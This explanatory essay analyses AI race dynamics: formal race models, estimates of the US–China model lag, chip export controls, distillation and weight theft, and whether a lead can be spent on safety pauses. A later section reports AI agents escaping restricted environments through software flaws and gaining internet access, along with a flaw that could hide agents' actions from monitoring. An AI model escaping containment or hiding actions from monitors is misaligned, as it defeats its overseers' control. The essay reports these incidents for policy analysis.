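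### Luck, secrecy and safer technology

Armstrong and colleagues give victory to the highest score, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two countries' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98% chance when m is 20. If m is infinite, the highest score always wins, as in the older model.

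Risk generally rises with m, because cutting corners gains little when m is low and luck mostly decides the winner. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge of both countries' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. With openness, countries that are far apart can see that they need not compete so hard in a race that luck mostly decides. But close rivals in a highly decisive race learn that even a small gain in speed matters. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore fits the end of a race better than the beginning.

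In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. Once the requirements became clearer, the United States spent far more and pressed ahead, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. AI may be going through a similar change. If more compute reliably brings more capability, a lead in compute better predicts who will win, and the race becomes more decisive.

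Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which the loser of the race can cause a disaster. Both sides are more careless in this version, because each country's own caution protects it less. This version seems closer to AI, since the lagging country's experiments can go wrong too.

In a working draft, Stafford and colleagues model two rival countries that decide in each period whether to use a technology now or learn more about it first. A country can use the newest version it knows how to build or, once it has learned enough, a weaker one it understands better. Countries gain knowledge at random, and one that learns enough can use the technology without any danger.

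Suppose enmity is fairly low (0.3), one country is a step ahead, and using the newest version carries a 21% risk of disaster. Neither country will use it at that risk. If the country behind catches up, both use the weaker version, which carries a 5% risk. Now suppose safety researchers cut the risk of the newest version to 16%. Both countries then use it at once. With the draft's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because they now use the newest version when they would otherwise have waited.

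Economists call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem when rivals are hostile, because they may use the dangerous version anyway, and safety research then reduces the damage. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model and predicts less risk compensation among companies that already work near the limit of what they can build. The result is therefore a weak argument against safety research in general, but a better one against assuming that a modest safety advance buys time, since a company might use the advance to justify an earlier release.

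Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of success may gamble on a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A laggard that is very far behind gives up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports in its title the same tendency for laggards to take risks.

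A lead meant to buy time could be more dangerous than either a tie or a very large lead if it leaves a hostile rival just close enough to catch up. But Stafford and colleagues warn against using their result as a general reason to widen or narrow the gap between great powers. In their model, lower enmity never raises the risk, so they think it may be better to build institutions that create trust.

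### Evidence from AI companies

The evidence that competition has made AI companies less careful is much weaker than the theory. In 2024, several prominent safety researchers left leading laboratories. Some had been on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, citing *The Economist*, says the researchers worried that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety procedures. Anthropic's later change to its pledge to pause may be another example, although companies also paused some of their work in 2026.

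Resignations show that well-placed people thought other goals were taking priority over safety. They don't show how much testing the companies skipped, whether more testing would have found anything, or how much of the hurry came from competition. A company with no rivals might still hurry because its investors want revenue or its researchers are impatient to see results. Measuring the effect of competition would require records of how long companies tested similar models, with and without a rival about to release one. Even then, shorter tests would not prove carelessness, since automated tools can do the same checks faster.

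Role-playing exercises can exclude some of these other causes, but their results depend on the players' ideas of how companies behave. In some of the games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a race between two American technology firms led both to ignore or minimize safety. The paper also finds that companies alone can start a race, especially when governments overlook the risks and leave them free to develop AI. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore not end the race unless it also bound the companies.

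The Manhattan Project shows that rivalry only partly explains why projects rush. Fear of a German bomb helped drive it, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. Yet the project did not slow down once it was clear that Germany would lose the war, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that it went on taking unnecessary risks even then.

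### Whether the United States and China are racing

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that winning an AI race would bring much advantage. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argues that the races for electricity, cars and computers made some inventors and companies rich but hardly changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. He considers nuclear weapons an exception because a country either had them or didn't. He compares AI to the stealth bomber, where a rival that falls behind has slightly worse planes. In his view, a country two years behind in AI would have somewhat worse AI and could steal or copy what it lacked.

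He allows one exception, in which AI suddenly begins to improve itself without limit and the leader pulls far ahead overnight. But then nobody would have time to correct the AI between versions, so the winner would probably lose control of it. He concludes that people can't consistently argue both that AI is too ordinary a technology to need alignment and that the race is too important to wait for alignment. If AI is ordinary, a delay does little harm, and if it isn't, alignment matters more than speed.

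This is a strong answer to people who hold both views, but it leaves out a takeoff that lasts months. In Gan's 18-month example, a rival three months behind would have covered only half the distance when the leader finished. That gap could be a large military advantage, and the leader might still have had time to test its models along the way. Alexander, writing before GPT-5, doubted a fast takeoff partly because compute often limits progress. Progress in Gan's model still speeds up sharply with that limit included, though mostly because of the feedback Gan assumes. The value of a lead therefore depends mostly on how far AI can speed up its own development.

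Another objection is that, although superintelligence could be decisive, China is not racing to build it. On this view, Chinese policy gives higher priority to using AI throughout the economy than to reaching superintelligence first. These aims can be separated, and Katzke and Futerman did so for the United States in December 2024, when they judged that most of Washington wanted a general technological advantage over China rather than superintelligence in particular. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had just recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, but the recommendation had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy.

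People who believe the United States and China are racing to superintelligence can point to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues, who report the announcement, add that the American Enterprise Institute used it to argue that a unilateral halt would give China an enormous advantage. A company's roadmap is not state policy, though the Chinese government intervenes in private firms more readily than the American government does. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, predicts that the race between the two countries will intensify.

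A leader also cannot safely assume that a rival's priorities will stay the same. The chips, engineers and data centers a country acquires to spread AI through its economy would also help it build stronger models. The space race shows how fast priorities can change. President Eisenhower had chosen not to hurry the American satellite program, but he made it a priority after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States had a satellite in orbit within four months. An American breakthrough in AI could have the same effect on China. China would need far longer to match superintelligence than the United States needed to launch a satellite already in development, but a government that slowed down because China was not racing would still have to watch for China to start.

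Assuming the worst about a rival can also do harm. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States began a rapid buildup of intercontinental missiles. In 1961 it learned that its estimates were wrong and that the Soviet Union had only four of these missiles, while it had 40 itself. The United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

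## How long a lead lasts once the leader slows

A lead in AI is harder to measure than a lead in missiles, partly because people use the word for four different things.

### Four things people call a lead

The capability gap is how much better the leader's best model is than the follower's, on some scale of ability. The compute advantage is how many times more compute the leader has. The calendar lag is how many months the follower is behind, and the catch-up time is how long the leader could pause before the follower caught up. A country that wants to pause needs to know its catch-up time, but nobody can observe it until a leader pauses.

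When progress speeds up, the gap between the leader and a rival grows even if the lag in time stays the same. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a rival that stayed three months behind would trail by about 4% of the total distance after the first three months and by about half of it at the end.

A country with much more compute can still have only a short lead. Using figures for 2025, the AI Futures Project expected China to be three to six months behind even if the United States had five times as much compute. Both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. Google, probably the company with the most, had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had barely 1%. A country with fewer chips could therefore narrow the gap by giving a larger share of them to a single project.

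The difference between the lag and the catch-up time matters most for a pause. A follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which is progress it gets from the leader's work through publication, copying of model outputs, hiring or theft. The difference depends on how much progress comes from each, because only diffusion fades when the leader stops.

Gan compares followers that are all six months behind and moving at the same speed when the leader stops. The compute column below follows from his assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research.

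| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Its research compute, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 2% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 months |
| None | 50% | 6.0 months |

The last follower learns nothing from the leader but keeps pace with half the leader's compute, because the leader had that much six months earlier. If a follower six months behind had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. All these followers would look equally far behind in tests of their models, but the leader could safely pause almost three times as long against the first follower as against one with equal compute.

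### The catch-up formula

Suppose that the follower gains *a* points of capability a month from its own research, and that diffusion closes a share *d* of the gap each month. The follower then learns quickly from the leader while it is far behind and slowly once it is close. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is

speed = a + d × G

When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at this speed. Since a + d × G equals d × (G + a/d), the sum G + a/d shrinks at the constant rate *d*. The sum starts at G₀ + a/d, where G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and it has fallen to a/d when the follower draws level. It therefore has to shrink by a factor of 1 + u, where

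u = d × G₀ / a

is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the start. The time this takes is

T = ln(1 + u) / d

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag was G₀ / (a + d × G₀) months. Dividing T by that lag gives

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio of catch-up time to lag is close to 1 for a follower that does nearly everything itself, and it rises as diffusion becomes more important. A lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months give a ratio of 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9 and *d* about 13% a month.

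The extra six months arise because the follower gains less from the leader's work after the leader stops. If the gap is 100 points, the follower at first gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13.2 from the leader's work. At that combined rate of 16.6 points a month, it would close the gap in six months, which is the lag. But six months after the leader stops, the follower has gained only 69 points. By then it gains only about 4 points a month from the leader's work, and the remaining 31 points take another six months.

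The 12 months are an input to this calculation. The AI Futures Project judged that the lag was 4 to 8 months and the catch-up time roughly 12, and Gan worked out how much diffusion would make both true, so the results are only as reliable as those judgments. With a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion must supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, the six-month case gives the 81% in the table.

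The formula also assumes that everything the leader knows leaks out eventually, and that it leaks faster when the gap is wider. If the leader keeps its most important methods secret, the follower will have to rediscover them through its own research, and the last part of catching up will take longer.

### Slowing without stopping

A leader that only slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Suppose it advances at a steady pace *v*. The gap then moves towards

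G = (v − a) / d

where the leader's pace and the follower's are equal. If *v* is smaller than *a*, this number is negative, which means that the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches its goal first.

In the 100-point example, the leader could cut its pace by almost four fifths, from 16.6 points a month to 3.4, and still not fall behind. But the time it could stop for without being caught would gradually shrink. At 5 points a month, the gap would fall towards 12 points and the catch-up time towards three months. If the leader then found something alarming in its newest model, it would have three months to deal with it, compared with 12 at the start.

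Gan finds a similar pattern in his full model, where the leader normally spends half its compute on making models stronger. The leader stays ahead if it spends at least about 0.86% this way. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. At the 5% that the AI Futures Project has proposed, the leader stays ahead, but its catch-up time falls as low as 4.5 months. With a ceiling on the danger per month, it falls to only 1.5 months, because the ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when the follower can almost catch up.

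The 0.86% is so low because Gan's follower does little research of its own. If the leader and follower had the same compute, *a* would be about as large as the leader's full-speed pace, and the leader could hardly slow.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Several organisations estimate the lag between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute has published a comparison, reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gives an Epoch AI figure for November 2026.

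Some of these estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Customers can use a closed model only through the company's own service.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American models | About 8 months |
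| UK AI Security Institute, 2026, in NDTV | Chinese open-weight models and the best closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models from any country | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, November 2026, in Ahmed | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figure of four months since January measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It is easy to mistake for China's lag because Chinese companies have released many of the best open-weight models, while American companies keep most of their best models closed. The two lags can differ, since American companies can also release open-weight models and Chinese companies can keep stronger models private. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) claims that Chinese laboratories have begun keeping stronger models private.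 If so, comparing open models with closed ones makes China look further behind than it is.

Public tests can also understate the American lead. Companies use new models internally before anyone outside can test them, and Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. The models companies use internally matter most in a race to automate AI research.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek described V4 Pro as roughly equal to the American models of the time. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that it or others had kept private so that developers could not train their models on the questions. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI found V4 Pro nearly level with the American models in mathematics but closer to GPT-5, then eight months old, in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and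 software. The UK institute put the same model four to seven months behind.

These sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing. CAISI finds that it is widening, the UK institute finds that it is narrowing, and the independent Artificial Analysis index shows it staying roughly constant, according to The Decoder, which suspects CAISI of a political agenda. CAISI (2026) later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but still behind the leading American models.

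Part of the disagreement arises because scores jump with each model release, so a follower's model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier model from the leader. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 explains that the lag can be measured from the leader's model with the next higher score, from the one with the next lower score, or from smooth trend lines through both sets of scores, and prefers the trend lines.

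In Epoch AI's scores, the gap between American and Chinese models can depend heavily on the date of the comparison. In July 2025, a new model from Alibaba scored 145, about 2 points below the best American model. By December, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154 and DeepSeek's newest model scored 145, so the gap was about 9 points. Each score is uncertain by roughly 3 points either way. According to Epoch AI, the top score rises by 14 points a year, so 3 points equals two or three months of progress.

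On the same index, a gap in points does not translate directly into a lag in months. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, but Epoch AI measures a lag of four months. Several strong closed models released in quick succession would explain the difference, because they widen the gap in points without adding much to the lag.

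Other claims are too vague to convert into a specific number of months. Anthropic puts American systems "at least several months" ahead. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the researcher Kyle Chan described the lag as several months or more. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. A 3% difference could take a week or a year to close, depending on how fast scores are rising and how hard the last questions are. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, briefly led a popular coding leaderboard in 2026, but that is weak evidence about the other abilities that AI research requires.

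Most of the recent estimates of the lag fall between four and nine months. If Chinese developers' progress is split between diffusion and their own research in the same proportion as in Gan's six-month case, they would take 8 to 18 months to catch up. If they get only half of their progress from diffusion, they would take about 5½ to 12½ months. A good estimate of diffusion would therefore help a government planning a pause at least as much as a more precise measurement of the lag.

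### The compute advantage

The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Nvidia is the American company that dominates the market. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which projects that Huawei's total AI chip output in 2026 will have 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. Anthropic also cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

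Neither number measures the current ratio of the two countries' research compute. The Huawei comparison covers one year's production by two companies. It omits the chips Google and Amazon make for themselves and the American chips that Chinese companies have bought, rented or smuggled. The 11-to-1 estimate assumes a policy the United States had only partly adopted.

In Gan's model, even an 11-to-1 compute advantage, taken at face value, would not give the United States a 12-month catch-up time. A follower with an eleventh of the leader's research compute does research about 30% as fast. If it started six months behind, it would catch up in a little under nine months, or about seven if it had a fifth of the leader's compute. The 12-month figure requires the follower's research to be as slow as if it had only 2% of the leader's compute. That might be true if Chinese developers use their chips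 less well or spread them too thinly, but both problems are easier to fix than a shortage of chips.

### Chip controls and ways around them

Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or access to them abroad. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed a licence before November 2026 to send such chips to about 40 countries, or to a Chinese company anywhere. But these rules covered the sale of chips, not their use, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a foreign data center. The *Financial Times*, cited by Anthropic, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models this way in Southeast Asia.

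On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this kind of remote access, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or about 20 other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data center starts using them for such a customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies. If a data center refuses to identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

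The limit on renting without a licence equals the combined power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips would take about five months to complete a training run as large as the one Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, and about 19 months for Alibaba's larger Qwen3 Max, on a rougher estimate. Small customers can therefore keep renting, but a company that wants to train a frontier model in a reasonable time needs a licence.

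The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that reports on its chips every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as well, with an exception for approved buyers. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get permission.

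The rule still has several gaps. The limit applies to a single data center or a linked group of them, so a company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be awkward for one huge training run but adequate for many smaller experiments. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. Officials will decide on licenses case by case, so the rule's effect depends on who decides and what else they want from China.

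Recent enforcement gives some reason for doubt. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The new rule came out as Trump set off to meet Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

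Smuggling can happen on a large scale. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Smuggled chips are a worse problem than rented ones for a leader planning to pause, because a foreign data center can cut off a customer, but nobody outside China can switch off chips located there. If the new rule pushes companies from renting to smuggling, China could end up with less compute but more of it beyond foreign control.

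Critics of export controls argue that they give China a strong reason to make its own chips and to use the ones it has more efficiently. Anthropic replies that China started investing heavily in chipmaking before the controls and still lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits and enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. It adds that finding more efficient methods takes many experiments, which also use compute. Executives of Chinese laboratories say that a shortage of chips holds them back. Neither side is neutral, since Anthropic competes with these laboratories and the executives want to buy more American chips. But the executives' complaints suggest that the controls have had some effect.

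### Copying and theft

Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fake accounts with American companies to collect their models' outputs. A joint November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data.

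If that is right, diffusion is high and the catch-up time may be much longer than the lag. But according to NDTV, some observers took Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese companies no longer simply copy American systems, and OpenAI's Dean Ball described it as a genuinely capable model. The worse Chinese developers are at doing their own research, the longer the United States could pause before they caught up, so playing down their ability also makes a pause look safer.

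Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that this kind of copying is illegal, and wants American companies to share information about the accounts behind it. Chip controls also help, because distillation takes a lot of compute. But Chinese laboratories also use American models as research assistants, which speeds up their own research, and that is separate from diffusion in Gan's formula. A leader that stopped improving its models but kept selling them could keep helping its rival this way throughout the pause, and this help would matter more as AI got better at AI research.

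The spread of knowledge through publication and hiring is harder to stop. A leader will want to share safety research, some of which may also help make models stronger. Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them.

Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be far more sudden. The thief would get the whole model at once, so the gap and the catch-up time would both fall to zero. The leader would still have its compute, and in Gan's example a follower with an equally good model does its own research at 13% of the leader's full-speed pace. A leader that resumed at once would therefore soon be ahead again, but it would have to give up its pause. If a rival had a 5% chance of stealing the weights each month, the chance of getting through a 12-month pause without a theft would be 54%.

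The November rule removed a Biden-era export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight notes. The control was part of a larger set of regulations that the government never enforced, and a licence requirement would have done little to stop a spy. Protection against theft depends on the security of the companies' own computers.

### How much time each measure adds

Gan estimates how much three changes would add to a 12-month catch-up time. Halving the rate at which diffusion closes the gap, which represents better security, adds 2.9 months. The other two changes represent chip controls. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months.

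Slower growth adds so little because it takes time to have an effect. In the model, the follower's research capacity normally doubles in a year. At half that growth rate, it still rises by 41%, and most of the capacity the follower will use during the pause already exists when the pause begins. Controls that begin when the leader pauses therefore come too late to help much.

For small changes, the formula implies that a 10% cut in the follower's own research adds a tenth of the lag, and a 10% cut in diffusion adds a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a 12-month catch-up time and a six-month lag, each cut adds about 0.6 months. But for a follower that does nearly all its own research, the catch-up time is about the same as the lag, so a crackdown on copying would add almost no time.

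All of Gan's cases begin with a six-month lag. A country that limited copying and chip sales for a couple of years before pausing might also start from a longer one. Anthropic, which is arguing for such limits, thinks that stopping both could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That is much longer than any lead recent measurements show.

The new restrictions will provide some evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on American models and rented chips. Ahmed reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind as the limits on both take effect. If that happens, the developers probably did depend on them. If the lag stays at six or seven months even though the restrictions are working, Chinese companies must be doing more of the research themselves, and a pause would be riskier than it seemed with the same lag before the restrictions.

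## The argument for spending a lead on safety

A country that could safely stop for a year still has to choose to stop. The case for using a lead to make AI safe therefore depends on people's decisions as well as on chips and secrecy. It has five premises:

1. The United States and its allies, or one of their companies, can secure a large lead.
2. The leader will know roughly how large the lead is.
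3. The leader will spend it on safety instead of getting further ahead.
4. The time will be enough to make superintelligence safe.
5. Whoever then has superintelligence will use its power acceptably.

The plan fails if any of these five premises is false. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only about a third of the time. They are not independent, since a larger lead makes it more likely that the time is enough, but it also gives the winner more power, which makes the last premise harder to defend.

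### The cases made by Aschenbrenner and Anthropic

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the argument in 2024 with a series of essays called Situational Awareness. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, because billions of automated researchers might do decades of weapons development in that time. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31.

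Aschenbrenner expects that the United States would rush through takeoff for fear of China if it were only two months ahead. With a two-year lead, it could use some of that lead for safety, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of takeoff or by moving much of its compute to alignment. He considers a treaty fanciful, at least early on, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. His alternative is modeled on nuclear policy after 1945, when the United States led and then offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build weapons.

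To secure the lead, he would start with secrecy. He expected that within a few years American algorithms would be worth as much as having a data center 10 or even 100 times larger, but he thought Chinese spies could easily steal them. He wrote that the most important ideas could be passed on in a one-hour call.

His military argument makes his safety argument harder to believe. If a few months' lead could decide who dominates the world, a leader gives up a great deal by spending six months on safety. A leader two years ahead would still have 18 months left, but one six or seven months ahead, which is nearer to recent estimates, would have almost nothing left and, by his reasoning, should keep racing. So his argument supports slowing down only for a leader much further ahead than the United States seems to be.

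Anthropic made a more recent case in May 2026, in the paper that suggests a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible. It argues that when Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also argues that the leader's own safety standards matter. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common method for getting around models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

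But the paper contains no promise to slow down. In its favorable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", so nobody is using it to pause. The democracies use the time to write rules for AI, spread American products and strengthen their cyber defenses. Those uses may be worthwhile, but they don't slow the takeoff to give alignment researchers more time. Amodei's later call to pace the frontier comes closer to a plan for spending a lead, though he also wants to stay ahead of China.

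### Knowing the lead, and whether it is enough

A leader has to choose the length of its pause before it can see how fast its rival catches up. If it plans to pause for 12 months but the rival needs only six to catch up, the rival will overtake it halfway through. It can reduce this danger by pausing for less time than it thinks it has, or by watching the rival and resuming early. Resuming early works only if the leader can see the rival's best models, and public tests may miss a private or stolen one. The leader therefore needs a cautious estimate of the catch-up time rather than an exact one, which means it can spend only part of its lead on safety.

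Whether the remaining time is enough depends on how hard alignment is. Aschenbrenner's six months would fall within Greenblatt's Plan C, which Greenblatt expects to end in a hasty handoff to AI. Even Anthropic's upper figure of 24 months is less than the three years or more that Greenblatt would like after the first trustworthy AI researchers exist, and far less than MIRI wants.

Gan estimates the effect of a pause by the leading country while the other keeps racing. In his model, the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe is 80% if both race at full speed. If the leader instead spends the first 12 months of takeoff on safety research, the chance falls to 29%. Halving diffusion would allow a pause of about 15 months and reduce the chance to 18%. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the chance is still 49% with the best single pause.

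By this estimate, a year's pause is well worth having but would still leave a worrying amount of risk. The estimate assumes that the leader spends its entire lead on the pause, so the follower catches up just as the pause ends. It also assumes that the first country to finish takeoff can end the danger from the other country's AI.

### What companies did in 2026

The best evidence on whether leading AI companies would stop is their recent behavior. OpenAI has twice paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

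OpenAI paused some of its training in August, after the attack on Hugging Face and signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company used the time to test and strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports.

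The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that test AI safety, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the nonprofits that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but they had not checked the repairs.

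In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic also reported halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that a company can stop despite competition. OpenAI stopped twice while Anthropic and Google were close behind, and it acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". But both stops followed an actual escape, and together they lasted 25 days, about a seventh of the six months Aschenbrenner had in mind. OpenAI spent that time mostly on containment and monitoring, which can be finished in weeks. A company that stopped to solve alignment would have no such list of repairs, and could not tell its investors when it would resume.

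Anthropic's written policy explicitly links a pause to a lead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs for more capable models, used to commit the company to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

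The reasoning is similar to Aschenbrenner's, since a company with careless rivals close behind may do little to reduce the danger by stopping alone. But the condition is hard to meet in an industry where several companies release similar models within weeks of each other. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as significant. Its August pause shows that it will stop some work even when the condition isn't met. The policy gives no assurance of a long pause unless Anthropic is well ahead, and even then the company can change the policy again.

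### Competition at home

Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China, and its three leading companies are a few weeks apart. None of them can spend that year on safety, because a company that paused development for two months would fall behind its two American rivals long before a Chinese company caught up. Each therefore behaves as if it had a lead of only weeks.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect with a model in which three companies compete for a commercial prize worth half of everything the industry stands to gain. Each month of head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8%. If any of them caused a catastrophe, all three would lose everything.

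A company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard, H, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the value lost each month by earning profits later, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the total value. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the answer is 0.0825. Fear of losing the prize accounts for 0.075 of this. Another 0.005 arises because each company bears only a third of the loss when its own speed adds danger. If all three slowed together, their odds of winning would not change and they would count the whole danger, so they would accept any month that lowered H by at least 0.0025.

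When three companies race, each puts half its compute into capability research, and takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common limit that best serves their joint interests, each puts in 0.06% of its compute, takeoff lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. If only one company cuts its share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance falls to 57%. One company's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the common limit would.

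Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would use half their compute for research, so powerful competition is an assumption of the model and not a finding. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common limit still reduces it to about 4%, but the contest for the prize accounts for less than half of the improvement on average. A more secure, qualitative conclusion is that a company's restraint protects its rivals as much as itself, while the company bears most of the disadvantage.

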